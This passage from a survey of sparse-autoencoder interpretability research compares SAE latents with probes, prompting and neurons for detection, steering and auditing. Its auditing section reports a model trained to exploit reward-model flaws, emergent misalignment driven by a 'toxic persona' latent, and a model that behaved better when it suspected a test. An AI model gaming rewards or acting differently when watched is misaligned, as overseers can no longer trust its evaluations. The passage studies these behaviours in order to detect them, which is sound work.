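In the detection test described earlier, the labels of the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 accuracy, and those of the SAE with nearly random atoms averaged 0.88. With random encoder directions, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

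Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they write that their baselines match trained SAEs. They chose the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across the three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, in 21 of 30 on classification and in 20 of 30 on editing.

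The "nearly random" atoms also have considerable room to learn. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that direction, while two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the maximum from 0.6 to 0.31. Under that limit, classification fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the atoms' exact directions seem to matter surprisingly little for these scores.

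The labels for the SAE with nearly random atoms scored 0.88 because the detection test depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and this SAE's encoder was fully trained. A good label is therefore little evidence that the atom points in the right direction. The score also does not show that random latents are easy to label. Random encoder directions are the more relevant control for that, and most of their labels did poorly.

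Testing single latents may be the wrong approach if an SAE represents concepts with groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues answer this objection by reporting that a trained SAE beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8% when classifiers used five latents. The size of the gap again depends on the choice of baseline. On layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.85 with five latents, while the SAE with nearly random atoms scored 0.72.

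The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and comparing them on each measure separately.

### Hard negatives and counterexamples

A test is easy when its inactive passages are chosen at random. A harder test uses passages that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the latent if the label is right. Templeton and colleagues did this informally for a latent that was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. The latent might have responded to Python mistakes, to typos in general, or to errors in code. It was also active on the same bug in C and Scheme, so it was not limited to Python, and it was inactive on typos in English prose, so it did not respond to typos in general. It was also active on division by zero,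 which involves no typo. The team concluded that the latent represents a broad range of code errors, though they suspect that other latents represent other kinds.

A label can also be too vague to distinguish one latent from another. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe tests of whether a description fits unrelated latents equally well. They also cite CE-Bench, by Gulko and others, which uses contrasting stories to test how specific latents are.

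Labels for abstract behaviour need such tests most. Several research groups have identified "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and other text. But the solutions also differ in style, and often contain words like "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or wording. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text.

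Ma and colleagues first inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations in the main paper, between 23% and 66% had a large response of at least 0.8 standard deviations. They tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest response, which probably raises these figures a little.

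They then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that raised the latent above half of its highest activation on reasoning text
- paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the meaning but lowered the latent to less than 5% of that highest activation

After up to ten rounds per latent, Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

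Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity itself favours such cues. Suppose a word that signals reasoning contributes an amount of 1 along its own direction, while the rest of the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 other directions, all perpendicular. Both parts have a squared length of 1. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, the shrinkage derived earlier subtracts 0.2 from each amount and sets any negative result to zero. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8, and the other 100 coefficients become zero.

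The experiment is good reason to distrust "reasoning" labels based only on a comparison of activations. However, its standard is strict, because a few counterexamples from a deliberate search can be enough to reject a label that fits most ordinary text. It also does not rule out that the model represents reasoning across many latents together, or that some latents respond to a mixture of wording and reasoning, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

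### Evidence that would support a label

Lamsiyah and colleagues call the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. They call it moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen text, both where the latent is active and where it is not. Stronger evidence comes from hard negatives and counterexamples, and from showing that the label distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

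To test the "bridges" label, researchers would need passages that activate the latent at every strength, and a separate collection of text about bridges chosen without looking at the latent. The collection would show that the latent's recall is only 20%, which the detection test missed. To claim that the latent makes the model write about bridges, they would also need to test its effect on the model's output. To claim that the model learned the concept, they would also need to show that a random model has no equally good latent.

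How much testing a label needs depends on how it will be used. In an attribution graph that explains one answer, the label mainly has to fit the latent's activity and effect on that prompt, so low recall on other text may not matter. A deception monitor that relies on a latent needs high recall, because it would miss any deceptive text that doesn't activate the latent.

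## Testing latents in prediction, steering and auditing

In practice, a well-labelled latent is useful only if an easier method can't do the same job, and which method is easier depends on the job. To predict a known concept, such as whether a request is harmful, one can label some examples and train a linear probe on the raw activations. To change a model's behaviour, one can write a prompt, fine-tune the model, or add a direction computed from labelled examples. Someone looking for a problem that nobody has specified has no labels, but can read the data, search it by meaning, or ask another language model to read it.

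### Predicting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an address is in Manhattan. They took the last token's activation from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared it with logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

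An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks, but it might present that information in a more convenient form. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a linear classifier can almost always fit 20 training examples, even if their labels are random. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise.

To test this fairly, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes weren't an option.

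They then made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They changed the test text on eight datasets, for example by translating it.

Validation data are misleading in the last two settings, so one SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression in those. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of the four settings, and they often performed worse on changed text.

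One latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase at all, which its label did not indicate.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the baseline draw on multiple tokens, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens. Better codes don't seem to help much either, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues' classical search barely beat raw activations on similar tasks.

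### Harmful requests and a change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on a single task of more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are text designed to make a model comply. They also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. Another test set used different sources of text and jailbreaks absent from the probes' training data.

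A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the changed test set. The best single latents did worse. Probes with around 20 latents worked almost perfectly on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the changed test set, though the team had expected the opposite from a sparse probe. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which use every active latent. Their AUC was lower than that of probes on the original activations, by 0.0009 on the training data and by 0.048 on the changed set. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information that makes a probe robust, and no choice of latents could recover it.

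Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. They did not think this one result justified the decision on its own, but other groups had published negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, realistic tasks on which they beat the baselines should be easier to find. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

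They were less sure why the SAEs had failed. "Harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. Alternatively, the SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant features. Better training methods might fix the problem only in the second case.

### Editing one latent and keeping the error

Steering with an SAE means changing a code z to some new code z′ while the model runs. The activation h is the sum of the reconstruction and an error:

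h = b + Dz + e

where b is the decoder's offset. The edited activation should keep that error:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that without e, the measured effect includes damage from imperfect reconstruction as well as the effect of the edit. Suppose h is (3, 1) and the dictionary contains only the atom (1, 0), so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 1). Switching the latent off should give (0, 1). If the researcher drops the error, the result is (0, 0), and any change in behaviour might come from losing the second entry. With the formula, the model runs exactly as before if z′ equals z.

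When the edit sets a single latent j to a value α, the formula becomes

h′ = h + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the activation, so the natural baseline is another way of finding a direction. The simplest is the difference in means, which is the average activation on text with a concept minus the average on text without it.

The best-known example of such an edit comes from Templeton and colleagues, who set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version like this in May 2024. The result is good evidence that the latent affects the output in the way its label suggests. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful for control, because a sentence in the prompt can also make a model talk about a bridge. Because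 the value was so far above normal, the result also reveals little about what the latent does in ordinary use.

### Steering compared with prompts and plain directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A judge model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the strength of each edit using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

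They also tested how well each method detects the concept in text, using 144 labelled training examples per concept for the methods that need them:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
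| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering, and the SAE did worse than even the difference in means. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The detection test may have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

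The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst steering methods. This can happen when detecting a concept requires cancelling noise. Suppose the first entry of an activation contains a concept plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction to an activation raises the concept but also lowers the second entry, which is unrelated to the concept.

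Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's poor result to its labels, which were generated by an automated procedure that tends to describe single tokens and miss abstract concepts. The benchmark therefore tests the dictionary and its labels together.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the choice of latents was the problem. Some latents mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly promote certain words in the output, and few do both strongly. In one example, amplifying a latent that is active on the word "primary" made Gemma repeat "school" over and over, whereas amplifying a latent that promotes the word "hair" gave a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

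Their output score measures the second property with one run of the model. They amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how probable its most promoted tokens become. Vocabulary projection, described in the previous section, identifies these tokens from the latent's atom. Input-detecting latents were common in early layers and output-promoting ones in late layers.

On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 changed the results as follows:

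| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, as Arad and colleagues ran it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with a high output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, most of the improvement over Wu and colleagues' result appeared before any filtering, so other differences in the setup must have caused it. Filtering also removes concepts from the SAE's test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting are Wu and colleagues' published averages over all the concepts. The gap could therefore have narrowed partly because the SAE's average leaves out concepts that are hard to steer towards.

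Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They kept the 50 best matches per website and chose a steering strength for each latent. The resulting scores were close to LoRA's on several websites, though still below prompting's. Dropping the output score from the procedure made little difference, which suggests that the results depended mostly on accurate labels. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to act on than a typical automated description.

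Both replies let the researcher choose concepts for which the dictionary has a good latent. This is a reasonable way to test whether latents can steer at all, and they clearly can. It is weaker evidence that steering will work for someone who needs a particular behaviour, because the dictionary may not have a suitable latent. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking that a label is right than for products.

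Two later papers show that it is still unclear how to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour is not the best method. Other latents that resemble a linear probe's direction can work about as well, possibly because feature splitting has spread the concept over several latents. Latents close to the output can also be hard to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 46% of the tested latents at layer 36 of a 9-billion-weight model failed to respond at any tested strength, compared with 2.7% at layer 20.

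### Switching the language of a reply

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests a simpler kind of steering, in which a model has to answer questions in a chosen language. It uses 70 questions in 32 languages. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of replies in the right language with their relevance to the question. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means on activations | 84.5 |
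| Editing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting, instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Prompting, instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe direction | 48.6 |
| Difference in means on SAE codes | 42.3 |

The SAE edit did keep the reconstruction error, so damage from reconstruction doesn't explain its score. But the error can matter in another way. Write Δ for the difference between the averages for two languages. Since h = b + Dz + e, the averages satisfy

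Δh = DΔz + Δe

The plain method adds a multiple of Δh, and the SAE version adds a multiple of DΔz. The SAE's direction therefore omits any difference between the languages that ends up in the reconstruction error. How much of the gap this accounts for is unknown.

As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, the best settings also used different layers, 20 for the plain method and 25 for the SAE, which was available only at some layers. Both used a strength of 5, but the SAE version applies it to the code, so the vector it adds to the activation may differ in length. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a dictionary, though it is good evidence for choosing the plain method in practice.

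Steering beat prompting here too, though not in every language. The English instruction did better than the difference in means in six languages, including Swahili and Georgian. The prompting average includes an oddly low score of 7.1 for replying in English, but even a perfect score there would raise the average by only about 3 points.

### Benchmarks that compare one autoencoder with another

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them in eight ways. Three are the measures of loss recovered, automated interpretability and feature absorption from earlier sections. The other five are:

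- **Sparse probing:** how well a few latents predict a labelled concept.
- **RAVEL:** whether an edit can change one fact alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and spares other knowledge.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** whether deleting latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.
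- **Targeted probe perturbation:** whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's probe.

SAEs that reconstructed better at a given L0 did not reliably score better on the other tests. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs ranked near the bottom. But Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight measures when between 40 and 200 latents were active. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability for every type of SAE but made most types worse at keeping concepts separate. No single L0 was best for everything, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

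Some of this mismatch could come from noise in the tests, because noisy measures correlate weakly with other measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the evaluations by rerunning them on the same SAE, tracking their scores during training, and comparing some of them with known features in artificial data. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation failed badly. When these tests deleted 500 latents, the scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

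These were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led, so their lead now depends on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, but even this was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. On several other measures, a different one of the same four Matryoshka variants scored best in each of three training runs.

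Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

SAEBench also can't show that SAEs are worth using, since it mainly ranks them against one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

### Finding something nobody specified

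Almost all the tests so far begin with a named concept. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng and others argue that dictionaries are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has named yet. Training a probe or computing a difference in means requires labelled examples of a concept, whereas a dictionary offers thousands of candidate concepts without them. For example, a researcher with a set of headlines and their click rates can look for latents that are more active on the popular headlines and treat the latents' labels as hypotheses about what attracts clicks.

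SAEs have worked for a modest version of this use, checking datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting any harm. They used this finding to correct the data before running their comparison, in which a linear probe outperformed the SAE.

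Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI text, a latent that responded to full stops was one of the best at telling the two apart, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong.

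They then tested whether simpler methods would have found the same problems. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. When they ran the AI-text classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which reveals the problem. The SAE still had some advantages, because its latents were already labelled and it can list several separate cues, whereas a classifier gives one combined direction. The single latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled CoLA sentences. But the researchers found the simpler methods after they knew what to look for, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have thought of them without the SAE.

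A more ambitious test is to find a deliberately hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, some with the help of SAE latents, while the fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

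The exercise shows that latents can contribute to an audit, but not that they were necessary. Searching the training data by meaning was a strong baseline because the data contained documents about the flaws, but an auditor needs access to the data to do this. The successful teams had both the SAE and the data, so the teams' results don't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI used latents to study emergent misalignment, an unintended effect in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and others compared the activity of GPT-4o's latents before and after such training. One latent that became more active, which they called a "toxic persona" latent, responds to text by or about morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the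 original model caused misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced them.

A plain direction seems to be enough to control the behaviour. Soligo, Turner and others (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, averaged the activations on misaligned and aligned answers and took the difference. Removing this direction suppressed the behaviour, including in models trained on other data. The latent added an explanation, because the passages on which it was active suggested that the model had taken on a kind of character. A difference in means doesn't come with such passages. One could look for the text that activates the plain direction most strongly, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their classifier, but a mixture of several causes would be harder to recognise that way.

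Anthropic has also used latents to assess released models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, its researchers looked for latents whose activity on tests of bad behaviour had increased over the course of training. Several were related to fake or suspicious situations. When the researchers suppressed such latents, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising a test. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so a careful reader of its answers could have raised the same concern. To check whether the suspicion changed its behaviour, the researchers had to edit the activations, though a direction computed from contrasting prompts might have worked equally well for this.

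The February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 reported that, during training, the model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem and then repeatedly wrote down another, with growing signs of distress in its reasoning. Latents related to panic and frustration were active in these passages. They mostly matched what was already apparent from the text, and would have added more if the reasoning had looked calm. In 2026, auditors also began to use natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description.

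These cases partly support Peng and others' argument, because people learned things from latents that they had not set out to find. In most of the cases, a simpler method could have led to the same finding, but that judgement is made in hindsight, which biases it towards the simpler method. A fairer test would give several teams the same models with unknown faults, the same data and the same amount of time, and let only half the teams use a dictionary.

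## Neurons and written descriptions as alternatives to a dictionary

Simpler methods matched or beat dictionaries on many of the tasks in the previous section. In 2026, several groups also questioned whether researchers need a dictionary to divide a model into readable parts. The usual argument for one, which Cunningham and colleagues gave in 2023, has three steps:

1. Single neurons are unreadable because they respond to unrelated things.
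2. The cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.
3. Recovering the features takes a second model, such as an SAE, that learns their directions.

Cunningham and colleagues offered superposition only as a hypothesis, but Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, still give it as a reason to prefer dictionaries to neurons. A dictionary of MLP activations is much less useful if neurons are readable, and it may be the wrong solution if they are hard to read for a reason other than superposition.

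The dispute concerns neurons inside MLPs, not entries of the residual stream. In most current models, an MLP neuron computes a value a from the activation h and adds a multiple of one fixed vector w to the stream:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h), contribution = a w

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that stays near zero for negative inputs, so g acts as a gate. The other factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add a positive or negative multiple of w. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

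### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier comparisons between neurons and dictionaries often used the entries of the MLP's output instead of the neurons themselves, which makes neurons look less sparse than they are. If only one neuron is active, the output is that neuron's activation times its output weight vector, and nearly all of its 4,096 entries are non-zero. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

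Their main test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score is the difference between the two verbs' logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's influence on the score, kept the most influential units and set the rest to their average values. They then computed

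faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with no units) / (full score − score with no units)

Faithfulness is 0.9 if the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3.6, and a model with every unit set to its average scores 0. A reverse test set only the circuit's units to their averages, which should remove the preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, in a model with about 459,000 neurons at each token. Circuits of Llama Scope latents were no sparser, even though the comparison slightly favoured the SAEs by letting a circuit include the whole reconstruction error as one unit. The result depended on how the researchers estimated influence. With integrated gradients, a common method that averages gradients over several altered inputs, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than latent circuits. The gap closed with RelP, which freezes the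 attention patterns, rescaling factors and gates at their values for one input and needs only one gradient computation.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". These matched the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. On most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

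These results show that few neurons are needed to control a behaviour, but they do not show that each neuron has one meaning. The 23 neurons were selected for their clear descriptions and make up less than a tenth of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But transcoder graphs also need heavy pruning and grouping by hand, and unlike neuron circuits, they contain error nodes.

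### A different explanation of polysemantic neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that rejects all three steps of the argument. He calls his view a working hypothesis. He helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition in image models, and now thinks he misread it.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret,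 compared with almost none in the original. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

One proposed explanation for the neurons that still look polysemantic is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first learns to detect one pattern, then related patterns, and then patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Superposition predicts that a neuron's meanings are combined arbitrarily, because they rarely interfere, whereas recursive generalization predicts that each new meaning is related to an earlier one.

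Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly nine in ten poles do a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots of it. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 in Bricken and colleagues' test, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable.

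Part of this change comes from a different standard. A rater in 2023 who saw "iy" and "do it yourself" among a neuron's examples could reasonably have called the neuron polysemantic, while Cammarata counts a main job with offshoots as one job. He notes that the percentage depends on what counts as a single thing and how many weak activations are included. The models also differ greatly. Bricken and colleagues' neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is hard to explain as growth from a single idea, but it belongs to a far smaller model. The retrained image network is good evidence that some polysemanticity had ordinary causes, but it does not show how much of the polysemanticity in language models did.

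### Predicting when a neuron is active

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test more precise claims in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They list three findings that would have counted against neurons: that single neurons rarely have identifiable roles, that no short description covers the inputs on which they take extreme values, or that descriptions cannot predict when they are active. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

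They first set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each token, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its values. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

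AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

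"Readable" here means that a short description predicts a neuron's strong activations and their effects. The raters in 2023 also considered weak activations. Leaving out weak activations is reasonable if they hardly affect the model, and the labels of SAE latents also fit strong activations best. But an observer can't learn what a weak activation means from a description of the strongest 3%.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as the detection scores for latents, since telling activating text from random text is easy. The 73% figure is better evidence because the simulation has to get the activation amounts right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard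 analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, an important control because good descriptions would not show that single neurons are special if arbitrary mixtures of neurons were just as easy to describe.

The sparsity result drew a reply within weeks. In inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a research group tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, for example 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model and 37.9% in the smallest. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

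| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, this is about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, whereas an SAE for one layer typically uses tens or hundreds of latents. A fair comparison would require both to raise the loss equally, and SAEs often make a model's predictions considerably worse. The figures are consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because choosing between two forms of a verb is a narrower task than preserving the model's predictions on ordinary text.

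The group also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse if you count its shared expert, an MLP that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Under Goodfire's rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with K-means clustering had nearly the same effect. The group has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

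### Reading what a neuron contributes

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows program, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of the neuron doesn't mention "John", but the neuron promotes that name in both cases.

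*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read a neuron's output vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced the lens in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The result is a linear map for each layer that translates a direction into words the model is inclined to produce.

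Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

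The 1% figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its output can vary much less than the text that activates it. A neuron that responds to four kinds of text could easily pass this test. The result is therefore more useful for tracing a computation, which requires knowing what each unit passes on, than for inferring from an active neuron what the input was about. The lens also expresses everything in words, so it may miss contributions that have no natural wording.

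The advantage of neurons for safety work is that they need no further training. Like a dictionary, they also supply candidate concepts without labelled data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by reading their descriptions, top examples and J-lens outputs. At detecting harmful text, the chosen neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained with labels. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

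### What remains of the case for a dictionary

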